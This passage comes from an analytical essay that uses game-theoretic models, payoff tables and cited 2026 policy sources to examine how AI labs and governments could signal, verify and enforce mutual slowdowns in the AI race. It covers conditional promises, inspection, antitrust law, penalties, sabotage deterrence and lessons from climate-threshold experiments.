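A willing rival would therefore take a step that meant giving up 1.1 units of payoff, but a hard-liner would not. A lab that sees its rival take such a step can be sure the rival is willing, and both can hold back. Both kinds of rival would take a step that meant giving up 0.5, so it would reveal nothing, and neither would take one that meant giving up 1.5.

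There may be no sacrifice that a willing rival would make and a hard-liner would not. If the willing rival put the risk below about 10.6 per cent, it would gain less from being trusted than the hard-liner would. The sender must also trust the other lab, because its sacrifice is wasted if the other lab races anyway. With these numbers, no step can separate the two kinds unless the sender is at least 68 per cent confident that the other lab will respond with restraint.

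In practice, willing rivals and hard-liners will sometimes take the same step. How much that step should change a lab's belief depends on how many times more likely a willing rival is to take it than a hard-liner. The table shows the ratio that would raise a lab's belief to its threshold, assuming that every willing rival would then hold back.

| Risk of disaster | Confidence needed | Ratio needed, starting from 25% | Ratio needed, starting from 50% |
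|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 2.4 | None (already confident enough) |
| 15% | 63% | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 12% | 81% | 13.2 | 4.4 |

### Promises with a condition

A lab that promises to slow down if its rivals do avoids the worst outcome, which is holding back alone, as long as it can see what they are doing. A lab that is willing to cooperate therefore risks little by making the promise, but so does a lab in a prisoner's dilemma, which may hope to cheat later. This means a conditional promise reveals little about what a lab wants, though it does make cooperating less dangerous.

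Two such promises can also leave each lab waiting for the other to start. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed avoiding this by having a shared event start the pause. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers receive a warning and pause related work too. They resume only once they have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The weakness is that a developer whose model fails has a reason to keep quiet unless an outsider runs the test or sees the result.

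A rival also has to know what it would be matching. Anthropic's conditional offer in June covered a temporary pause as well as a slowdown. By November, its chief executive still wanted the industry to slow down but called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The two statements are compatible if Anthropic would match a slowdown but not a full stop. Still, a rival that had prepared to match a pause would have reason to ask whether the June offer stood.

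### Why everyone has to know that everyone knows

A lab that knows its rival is willing to hold back may still race if the rival might not know the same about it. Suppose two willing labs each put the risk at 12 per cent and so need to be 81 per cent confident that the other will hold back. After they exchange private assurances, one lab knows that the other is willing but sees a 25 per cent chance that its own assurance wasn't believed. A rival that didn't believe the assurance would race, so the first lab can be at most 75 per cent confident, and it races.

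More private messages may not help. In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), the economist Ariel Rubinstein imagined two players who gain from making a risky move together only in certain circumstances. Just one of them can observe those circumstances. Their computers send a message, a confirmation, a confirmation of the confirmation and so on, and each message has a small chance of getting lost. In theory the players never make the risky move, however many messages get through, because whoever sent the last one can't be sure that it arrived.

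A public event avoids this problem because everyone sees it and knows that the others see it too. A joint announcement by company leaders can create common knowledge in a way that a series of private calls cannot, and so can an accident. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario in which a slowdown begins after a "warning shot". Such an accident could raise both governments' estimates of the risk, and each would know that the other had seen it.

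### What outsiders can see

A government can be confident that a rival will hold back without trusting its motives, for example if inspectors report how the rival's data centres are being used. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The brakes change payoffs, but the warning signs can work by changing beliefs alone.

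In an assurance game, the inspector doesn't need to be perfect. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that its rival is holding back, and the inspector never raises a false alarm. If the risk of disaster is 15 per cent, a clean report is enough to persuade the lab to hold back too, provided the inspector catches secret racing at least 61 per cent of the time. At a 12 per cent risk, the inspector would need to catch it 85 per cent of the time, and at 20 per cent only 17 per cent of the time. False alarms also do harm, because a lab that wrongly believes its rival is racing will race too.

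How much an inspector can catch depends on where they are allowed to look.

| What the inspector examines | How soon it can reveal racing | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Often before they open, since large sites take time to build | What the chips are being used for |
| Large training runs | While they are under way, if the inspector can see records of computing use | Better methods that need less computing power |
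| Unreleased models | Soon after training, with access like an employee's | Projects the company doesn't disclose to the inspector |
| Staff | As soon as someone speaks up | Work that only a few trusted people know about |

Most of the useful evidence is inside the company. So an agreement that limits only construction is easier to check than one that limits research, but it restrains less of the race.

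The United States and China can't share an auditor or go to the same courts, as companies in one country can, and each would worry that the other's inspectors were there to steal secrets. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting with claims concrete enough to check. "We have trained nothing above this size" might qualify, but "our AI is safe" would not. The researchers describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. They also discuss how the two countries could develop methods that both trust, which matters because neither government is likely to rely on a tool that only the other side understands.

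Josefely distinguishes methods that need both governments from those that one government can use alone. Unilateral monitoring can begin before any agreement, and it may give each side enough confidence to start negotiating. But it is weakest for unreleased models and research methods, which a government can't easily see from abroad.

### Would a hard-liner have done the same?

The September White House accord has the broadest support of any attempt made in 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors that receives the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of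 accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

In December the six signatories agreed on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each should have formed its internal team, hired an auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each should have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have held a board committee meeting. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

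A hard-liner would accept all of this, because auditors and meetings cost a company of this size very little and nothing in the accord stops it from racing. The signatures should barely change anyone's estimate of what the companies want. Since the deadlines are easy to meet, missing them would be more revealing than meeting them. The accord could still become useful if the companies later agreed on a pace and asked the auditors to check that they kept to it.

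An auditor who checks whether safety controls work may never learn how fast research is moving, but an embedded evaluator with an employee's access probably would. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, as it had committed to do in September. A hard-liner would find such evaluators harder to accept, unless it could limit what they saw or published.

Even an honest evaluator with full access may fail to reassure a rival. Suppose the evaluator reports that a lab's research is speeding up, and the lab withholds the supporting evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason may be genuine, but a hard-liner could give it too. The rival cannot check the conclusion, and it has more reason to race after hearing that the lab is speeding up.

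An assessment meant to reassure rivals would have to cover something else, such as whether the lab had kept to an agreed pace. The evaluator could publish a yes or no without revealing how the lab's models worked, but rivals would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the lab.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites Reuters, which compared the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

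A rough calculation supports Häggström's view that a company loses little by waiting. Suppose each new model lets researchers work 1.5 times as fast as the last one did. A company that waits 14 days then loses less than five days of work at the new speed. A hard-liner that trains such a model every four months could easily accept this loss to look cooperative. A wait of 60 to 90 days would lose 20 to 30 days of work, which is a much stronger signal.

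The delay to Anthropic's next model is more substantial. The company put off the start of training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 staff moved to safety work, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Anthropic did not make the delay conditional on its rivals' actions.

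Some evidence suggests that the delay hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic had released its best model earlier that month, so it had less to lose by waiting. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. If investors reward a delay, a hard-liner has a reason to announce one. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that reaction beforehand, especially since AI stocks had fallen after the calls for a slowdown in September.

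A willing company is probably more likely than a hard-liner to delay in this way, but not many times more likely. Suppose a rival was 60 per cent sure that Anthropic had assurance preferences, and thinks a willing company is twice as likely to delay as a hard-liner. After seeing the delay, it should be 75 per cent sure. That could be enough for the rival to hold back at a 15 per cent risk of disaster, but not at 12 per cent. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, but a matching delay would give Anthropic much stronger evidence of OpenAI's preferences.

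Amodei also expects good practices to spread through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in those practices. If he is right, this changes the payoffs by making caution more profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. He also objects that Anthropic's attempt to lead pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

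### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Even companies that trusted each other completely might be legally unable to sign an agreement. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts ordinarily condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

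The danger depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead applies the law to several versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

- A company that decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, runs little legal risk because it has made no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.
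- A formal agreement between the companies carries the highest risk.

Commitments, warnings to rivals, verification and penalties for cheating all make a pause more likely to last. They would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a company that tested this would risk years of litigation and triple damages.

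That prospect can deter companies even from cooperation that a court would eventually allow. It also makes silence harder to interpret, because a company that is willing to cooperate may follow its lawyers' advice and refuse to promise anything.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions have asked them to protect cooperation on safety between AI labs. Guidance could make federal enforcement more predictable, but Felstead points out that state attorneys general don't have to follow federal enforcement decisions. A federal law requiring developers to stop at set capability thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a law was coming.

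## Changing payoffs: penalties, shared gains and safety progress

In a prisoner's dilemma, a side gains by racing even when it is certain its rival has stopped, so restraint requires changing the payoffs. In the running example with a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the payoffs are T = 0.50, R = 0, P = −0.45 and S = −1.40. Racing rather than holding back improves a side's payoff by 0.50 if its rival holds back and by 0.95 if its rival races. These two differences determine how large the change has to be.

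### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose each side expects a penalty F if it races. T and P both fall by F, while R and S stay the same. Once F passes 0.50, restraint is the better response to a restrained rival, and the game becomes an assurance game. Once F passes 0.95, restraint is also the better response to a racing rival, and the game becomes Harmony.

| Expected penalty | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed |
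|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.05 | −1.40 | Assurance game | 78% |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0 | −1.25 | −1.40 | Assurance game | 33% |
| 1.0 | −0.50 | 0 | −1.45 | −1.40 | Harmony | None is needed |

Between the two boundaries, the confidence threshold is (0.95 − F)/0.45. If a regulator sets the penalty just high enough to remove the temptation, each side must therefore be almost certain that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself. A penalty can also help when the game is already an assurance game. At a 12 per cent risk, an expected penalty of 0.4 lowers the confidence each side needs from 81 to 44 per cent, and one above 0.88 produces Harmony.

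The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so halving the chance of detection doubles the fine needed. At a 5 per cent risk of disaster, the fines are as follows:

| Chance of detection | Fine needed for an assurance game | Fine needed for Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| 25% | 2.00 | 3.80 |
| 10% | 5.00 | 9.50 |

A fine of 5 is five times the value of winning the race, which is probably more than any company could pay. Fines deter more easily in ordinary regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example in which protecting personal data costs an Indian company 100 million rupees a year, while a punished breach costs it 3.5 billion in fines and lost reputation. The company complies if the chance of a breach that leads to punishment is above 2.9 per cent. The book recommends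 that regulators invest in detection, since the fines are already large enough. Detection matters just as much in an AI race, but the fines may also be too small.

The penalty also has to fall on both sides. If only one side faces an expected penalty of 0.6, it becomes willing to hold back if its rival does, but the rival still races, so both race. If the penalty is 1.0, the penalised side holds back alone and gets −1.40, while its rival gets 0.50. Whoever imposes the penalty must collect it before the race ends, because a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay.

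### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes. In his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that complying with AI legislation should not protect them from lawsuits. He wants both regulation and liability because he thinks neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself.

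Nobody can sue after a disaster that kills everyone, so liability has to work through smaller accidents. Suppose, in the running example, that racing carries a 20 per cent chance of such an accident. To create an expected penalty of 0.6, the damages would have to be 3, or three times the value of winning. A company with assets worth 1 can't pay more than 1, so its expected penalty is only 0.2, and it would still race at a 5 per cent risk of disaster.

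The standard of reasonable care also limits how much liability can slow AI development. A company that develops AI as fast as possible but follows accepted precautions may owe no damages, even if everyone would be safer with the whole industry moving more slowly.

### Licences and legal speed limits

A regulator who can stop a training run doesn't have to wait for an accident or work out the right fine. Two of the five principles in Amodei's essay set limits on speed, and a third would work much like a licence. As Parekh summarises them, they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

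- The government or licensed third parties would test models, and could block internal training as well as releases.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. Häggström calculates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would add a total of 84 days if six more generations of models remained before humans lost control. On the same assumption, 60 to 90 days per generation would add 12 to 18 months. Amodei had written in September that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the legal version might provide a useful amount of time, while the voluntary one would not. Häggström thinks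 that a company on course to destroy the world should delay or stop whatever its competitors do.

A speed limit changes the game if it reduces what a cheater gains, even if it doesn't prevent all cheating. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the less a country improves its chance of coming first by accelerating alone, the less added danger it takes to deter it from doing so.

The capability thresholds, by contrast, would require a company that wanted to move faster to make its models safer first, so some of the effort that now goes into speed would go into safety. This would work only if the regulator could tell whether safety had really improved, which is difficult when nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

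All three rules would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. Amodei would combine them with tighter export controls, which slow China without its consent. The controls may make an American slowdown less risky, but they don't give China a reason to slow down too.

### Sharing the winner's gains

Two sides can also make racing less attractive by agreeing that the winner will share its gains. A penalty lowers T and P, while sharing lowers T and raises S. If the winner of a safe race gives the loser 0.6, winning is worth 0.4 and losing −0.4. At a 5 per cent risk, T falls from 0.50 to −0.07 and S rises from −1.40 to −0.83. P stays at −0.45 because each side is equally likely to give or receive.

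| Winner gives the loser | Game at a 5% risk | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 0.6 | Assurance game | 84% |
| 0.8 | Assurance game | 42% |

The switch comes when the winner gives up about 0.53. If it gives up the full 1, winning and losing are worth the same, and neither side has any reason to race. Sharing is also better than a penalty if the agreement fails, because two sides that race anyway are no worse off than before.

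The promise is hard to enforce, though, because the payment falls due after one side has won, when the loser has the least power to demand it. Companies could reduce this problem by owning shares in each other before anyone wins. Governments have no equivalent, and if victory brings military dominance, the winner can take back whatever it has given.

Improving the loser's payoff without reducing the winner's doesn't change T or R, so it can't turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If better defences raised the value of losing from −1 to 0, the confidence each side needs that the other will cooperate would fall from 63 to 46 per cent at a 15 per cent risk. At a 5 per cent risk, however, the same change would turn the game into Deadlock.

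Roussel and colleagues find, by contrast, that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. In their model, one side still wins and the other loses after both pause, so a milder defeat raises the value of pausing. The running example assumes that a pause stops the race. Whether softening defeat moves the switch point therefore depends on whether the agreed pause stops the race or one side still goes on to win.

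### Threats to disable a rival's project

A government that can't fine a foreign rival might threaten to sabotage the rival's project instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. They argued that a state would sabotage any rival project that looked likely to give its owner lasting dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage could deter everyone from trying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes possible attacks that escalate from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

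The threat of sabotage is meant to deter, as fear of retaliation does in a nuclear standoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues, as Ash did, that an AI race lacks fear of retaliation because nobody could strike back at the owner of a controlled AGI. Sabotage avoids this problem because it happens before the AGI is finished.

Sabotage lowers T, but it doesn't push T below R unless the racer also loses something. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 per cent, and sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, returning both sides to where they started. Racing alone is then worth 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.10, which is still above R. If the racer also lost 0.2 when its project was wrecked, racing alone would be worth −0.06. Sabotage has a larger effect on the side that held back, raising its payoff from −1.40 to −0.28.

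These figures leave out the danger of war. If each act of sabotage has a probability e of starting a war that lowers each side's payoff by 9, the saboteur's payoff is −0.28 − 9e. When e is above about 12 per cent, a side does better letting its rival race, so the threat of sabotage is no longer credible. Below that level the threat is credible, but sabotage prompted by a false alarm could start a war between two sides that were both holding back.

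*Against racing to AGI* identifies further weaknesses. Deterrence works only if each side believes that its project is at real risk of attack, and the attacker may be unable to do enough damage. Deterrence could escalate to nuclear war, but so could a race, and the paper reaches no conclusion about which danger is greater. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* responds to critics by arguing that building superintelligence creates the tension, whether or not states adopt MAIM.

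That reply is partly right, because states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. The same doubts weaken MAIM. A government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously won't risk a war to stop it, so its rival has little reason to be deterred. Sabotage therefore looks like the most dangerous way to lower T, and it is least reliable when governments are complacent.

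### Better evidence and safer AI

Players respond to the risk they perceive, so evidence can change the game even if the technology stays the same. Suppose a lab puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent, then sees a test result that is three times as likely if its AI will cause a disaster as if it won't. Its estimate should rise to about 14 per cent. Racing alone was worth 0.50 to the lab and is now worth −0.36, so it would hold back if it were at least 70 per cent confident that its rival would too.

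Roussel and colleagues think perceptions are already moving in this direction. They point to a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll is indirect evidence about governments, which don't always share the public's fears. Evidence can also be reassuring, and a lab that learns its AI is safer than it thought has more reason to race.

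Real improvements in safety have the same effect. If researchers reduce the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, the payoff from racing against a restrained rival rises from −0.20 to 0.20, and an assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Two sides that were already racing benefit, because their payoffs rise from −1.08 to −0.72. But two sides that were holding back at 12 per cent may start to race at 8, and they would then be worse off despite the safer technology, because each side's payoff would fall from 0 to −0.72.

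This is a reason to keep restrictions in place when the danger falls, not to avoid safety research, since an expected penalty above 0.20 would restore the assurance game. The effect on the race also depends on the kind of safety progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress favours pacing because it rewards firms for waiting. A method that makes a reckless race less deadly gives them no such reward.

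### What makes racing more tempting

A larger prize requires a larger penalty. If the winner takes 2 from the loser instead of 1, racing alone at a 5 per cent risk is worth 1.45, and the smallest penalty that removes the temptation to race nearly triples. Each advance that makes AI more profitable may therefore make an existing law too weak.

Investors can do similar damage by lowering R. Suppose shareholders punish each company by 0.3 when the whole industry slows down. At a 12 per cent risk, mutual restraint is then worth −0.3 and racing alone −0.2, so the companies are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links investor pressure to Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days rather than the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, soon after the company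 went public. The article doesn't show that investors caused the shorter wait, but a newly public company has an obvious reason to worry about its investors.

A delay of any given length matters more when the contest is closer. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are almost level. In their model, that is true of the leader, but the follower's temptation can grow as the gap widens. A policy that slows the follower may therefore reduce the leader's temptation to cut corners while increasing the follower's.

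### When fear of disaster fails to coordinate people

The running example treats racing as a single step with a known risk. In practice, labs advance in many steps, and nobody knows which one would be disastrous. Two experiments on climate change suggest that this kind of uncertainty can stop people from cooperating, even when they all want to avoid the same disaster.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges.

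With a known threshold, this is an assurance game. If the other nine each buy 15 chips, the tenth student saves €5.25 by buying none but loses €15 to the catastrophe. Eight of ten groups avoided the catastrophe, and in each of the two that failed, one student bought far fewer chips than they had pledged. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

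The researchers then let the threshold fall anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Each extra chip in that range cut the risk by one percentage point. A chip cost €1 and was worth €0.20 to the student who bought it, €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05. It was worth €2 to the whole group, so the game had become a prisoner's dilemma. Twenty groups played with an uncertain threshold, and for half of them the size of the loss was uncertain too. Catastrophe was certain in 16 groups. In the other four it was at least 80 per cent likely, and it happened. When only the threshold was uncertain, students proposed an average target of 166 chips but bought 77.

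Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point where cooperation breaks down. An expensive chip cost its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lay within a range of 10 chips, buying one more cut the risk by a tenth, which was worth €1.50. With a range of 20 chips, the reduction in risk was worth only €0.75. In theory, cooperation would therefore break down once the range exceeded 15.8 chips.

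| Where the threshold could be | Groups that avoided catastrophe | Students who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group cut the risk to 93% | 18% |

The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups. The new evidence is in the rows between them, which show a sharp change where the theory predicts one. People still cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, according to research cited in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

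The same arithmetic applies to AI. Suppose that one more step in capability is worth 0.5 to the lab that takes it, and that a disaster would make each of two labs lose 9. If the dangerous step is equally likely to be any of the next ten, a lab that takes the first step expects to lose 0.9, which is more than it gains, so it stops. If the dangerous step is equally likely to be any of the next thirty, the lab's expected loss is only 0.3 and it goes ahead, even though the two labs' combined expected loss of 0.6 exceeds the gain. Research that narrows down where the dangerous step lies could therefore help labs cooperate, but a modest improvement may have no effect if the range stays too wide.

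Labs can watch each other between steps and respond, which could help them, whereas these students bought their chips once, without seeing what the others bought. But labs also have far more to gain from going first. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when a natural threshold is too uncertain to deter people, they need to create their own deterrent, such as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The capability thresholds that Amodei proposes could be that deterrent for AI. A regulator who doesn't know where the real danger begins can still set a limit that every lab can see, and penalize labs that exceed it.

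## Acting when the game is uncertain

A company or government has to decide how fast to go before it knows which game it is in. If it holds back, a hard-line rival gets ahead, but if it races, it may start the race it feared with a rival that would have held back. In the running example with a 20 per cent risk of disaster, holding back against a hard-liner lowers its payoff from −1.80 to −2.60. Racing against a rival willing to hold back lowers it from 0 to −1.00, and then to −1.80 if the rival starts racing too.

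### Opposite advice about the same rival

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how states end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor, who takes them for weakness, demands more and stops believing the state's threats. In the spiral model, a state threatens a rival that was only frightened or angry. The rival becomes more hostile, and the state concludes that it should have threatened harder. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a teaching handout on the book, advises that a state should stand firm if the deterrence model applies and conciliate if the spiral model does.

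*War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) described the dispute between supporters of the deterrence model and the spiral model as mainly a disagreement about what the other state wants. The deterrence model fits a rival that prefers T to R, and the spiral model fits two sides in an assurance game. The match is loose, because a government can threaten punishment without racing.

People often defend racing as the safe choice when in doubt. Jervis cites a version of this argument from Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defence. Perle reasoned that if the Soviet Union was aggressive, the United States would need the extra weapons, and if it wasn't, the only cost would be wasted money. This overlooks that a peaceful rival might see the weapons as a threat and build its own. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has argued for speed in military AI because "the risks of not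 moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). Hegseth does weigh the risk of imperfect alignment, but he leaves out how China would respond.

Jervis thought that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume that others can see their motives are peaceful, and they notice threats more than cooperation. The Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War made little impression on the West. This is a reason to give a rival somewhat more credit than one instinctively would, but Jervis also noted that the politicians who tried to appease Hitler completely misread him.

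According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, when the rival is strong, or when the concession adds to the rival's power. Selling a rival advanced chips is a riskier gesture than publishing safety research, because the rival can use the chips to race if the gesture fails.

### A rule for deciding

Suppose a side would match its rival's restraint. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival has assurance preferences, and an 80 per cent chance that such a rival would hold back, given the rival's own doubts. A rival without assurance preferences would race. The side's confidence that its rival will hold back is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which it can compare with the threshold p*.

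| Risk of disaster | Confidence needed | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 81% | −0.86 | −0.59 | Race |
| 15% | 63% | −0.97 | −0.87 | Race, narrowly |
| 20% | 44% | −1.14 | −1.35 | Hold back |

Keeping the two estimates separate shows what kind of evidence would help. At a 15 per cent risk, raising either estimate by ten percentage points is just enough to justify restraint. At a 12 per cent risk, even proof that the rival has assurance preferences would not be enough, because there would still be a 20 per cent chance that it raced out of doubt. The side would also have to reassure the rival about its own intentions.

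The rule treats the rival's move as fixed, as Perle did. If the rival would see a side start to race and race in reply, racing brings P for certain, and the threshold falls to

(P − S)/(R − S).

This is 45 per cent at a 12 per cent risk and 31 per cent at a 20 per cent risk, so confidence of 56 per cent is enough in both cases. Whether the rival would notice and respond can therefore matter as much as what it wants. (The formula assumes that a side that held back could not respond in time if the rival raced. If it could, it would need even less confidence.)

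A side may also be unsure of its own payoffs because it doesn't know the risk. In the running example, it can use its average estimate, as long as the rival's behaviour doesn't depend on the true figure. If 5 and 20 per cent seem equally likely, it should act as if the risk were 12.5 per cent, and the original rule then requires 78 per cent confidence to hold back. With 56 per cent confidence it would race, although there is an even chance that the true risk is high enough to justify holding back. Research that established the true risk would therefore be valuable even before it made anything safer.

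### Measures that help in either game

Jervis advised states that can't be sure of a rival's intentions to choose policies that won't fail disastrously if their assumptions are wrong. Such a policy combines firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither politicians nor academics had fully worked out how to do this. In an AI race, some measures come closer to this combination than others.

| Measure | If the rival would match restraint | If the rival would race regardless |
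|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Gives each side evidence that the other is holding back | Reveals cheating and makes penalties possible |
| Conditional offer | Can start a joint slowdown | Costs little, because the rival never meets the condition |
| Small, reversible step | Gives the rival something to match | Loses a little ground and exposes the rival |
| Unilateral pause | Can end the race if the rival sees it and follows | Leaves the rival in front |
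| All-out acceleration | Starts or prolongs a race that neither side wanted | Avoids falling behind, but both still race |

A small step can be worth trying even when a side isn't confident enough to hold back for the whole race. Suppose two labs are racing at a 12 per cent risk, and one holds back for the first tenth of the race, with a tenth of the payoffs at stake. If the rival ignores this, the lab loses 0.09. If the rival joins in and both hold back for the rest of the race, the lab gains 0.97 over those nine tenths. The step is worthwhile if the chance of the rival joining in is above about 9 per cent, whereas holding back for the whole race would require 81 per cent confidence.

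The calculation works only while the lab can recover lost ground. A pause of a few weeks might decide the race near the end, so labs should try such steps early. A hard-liner might also match a small step in order to cheat on a larger one, so the step after each success should be only slightly larger.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

A side that trusted its rival and was cheated should worry most if the rival had good evidence of that side's restraint. Fear cannot easily explain cheating in that case, so the rival probably prefers exploiting the other side's restraint (T) to mutual restraint (R). Cheating is much weaker evidence of that preference if the rival had reason to be suspicious.

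One failure to reciprocate is strong but inconclusive evidence that the rival lacks assurance preferences. With the estimates above, it lowers the probability that the rival has them from 70 to 32 per cent. A second failure lowers it to 9 per cent, provided the two failures don't share a cause, such as the same false rumour.

Refusing inspections that would do a country little harm is another bad sign, but outsiders can misjudge the harm. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory because it did not trust American promises not to use them for spying, according to James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998). The paper quotes Nikita Khrushchev comparing the inspectors to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese. By 1972 the Soviet Union still barred inspectors, but it accepted an arms treaty that each side could check by satellite.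 A side whose inspectors are turned away should therefore offer a less intrusive check before concluding that its rival means to cheat.

Wrongly distrusting a rival is harder to notice than wrongly trusting one, because a side that never trusts its rival never finds out whether it could have. The best evidence that a rival can be trusted is restraint that lasts after penalties have lapsed, or where nobody could have imposed them. A worsening race doesn't show that the two sides misunderstand each other. Jervis points out that relations between the United States and Japan deteriorated throughout the 1930s, and that the threats mostly revealed a real conflict over China rather than creating one.

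### When both want restraint on different terms

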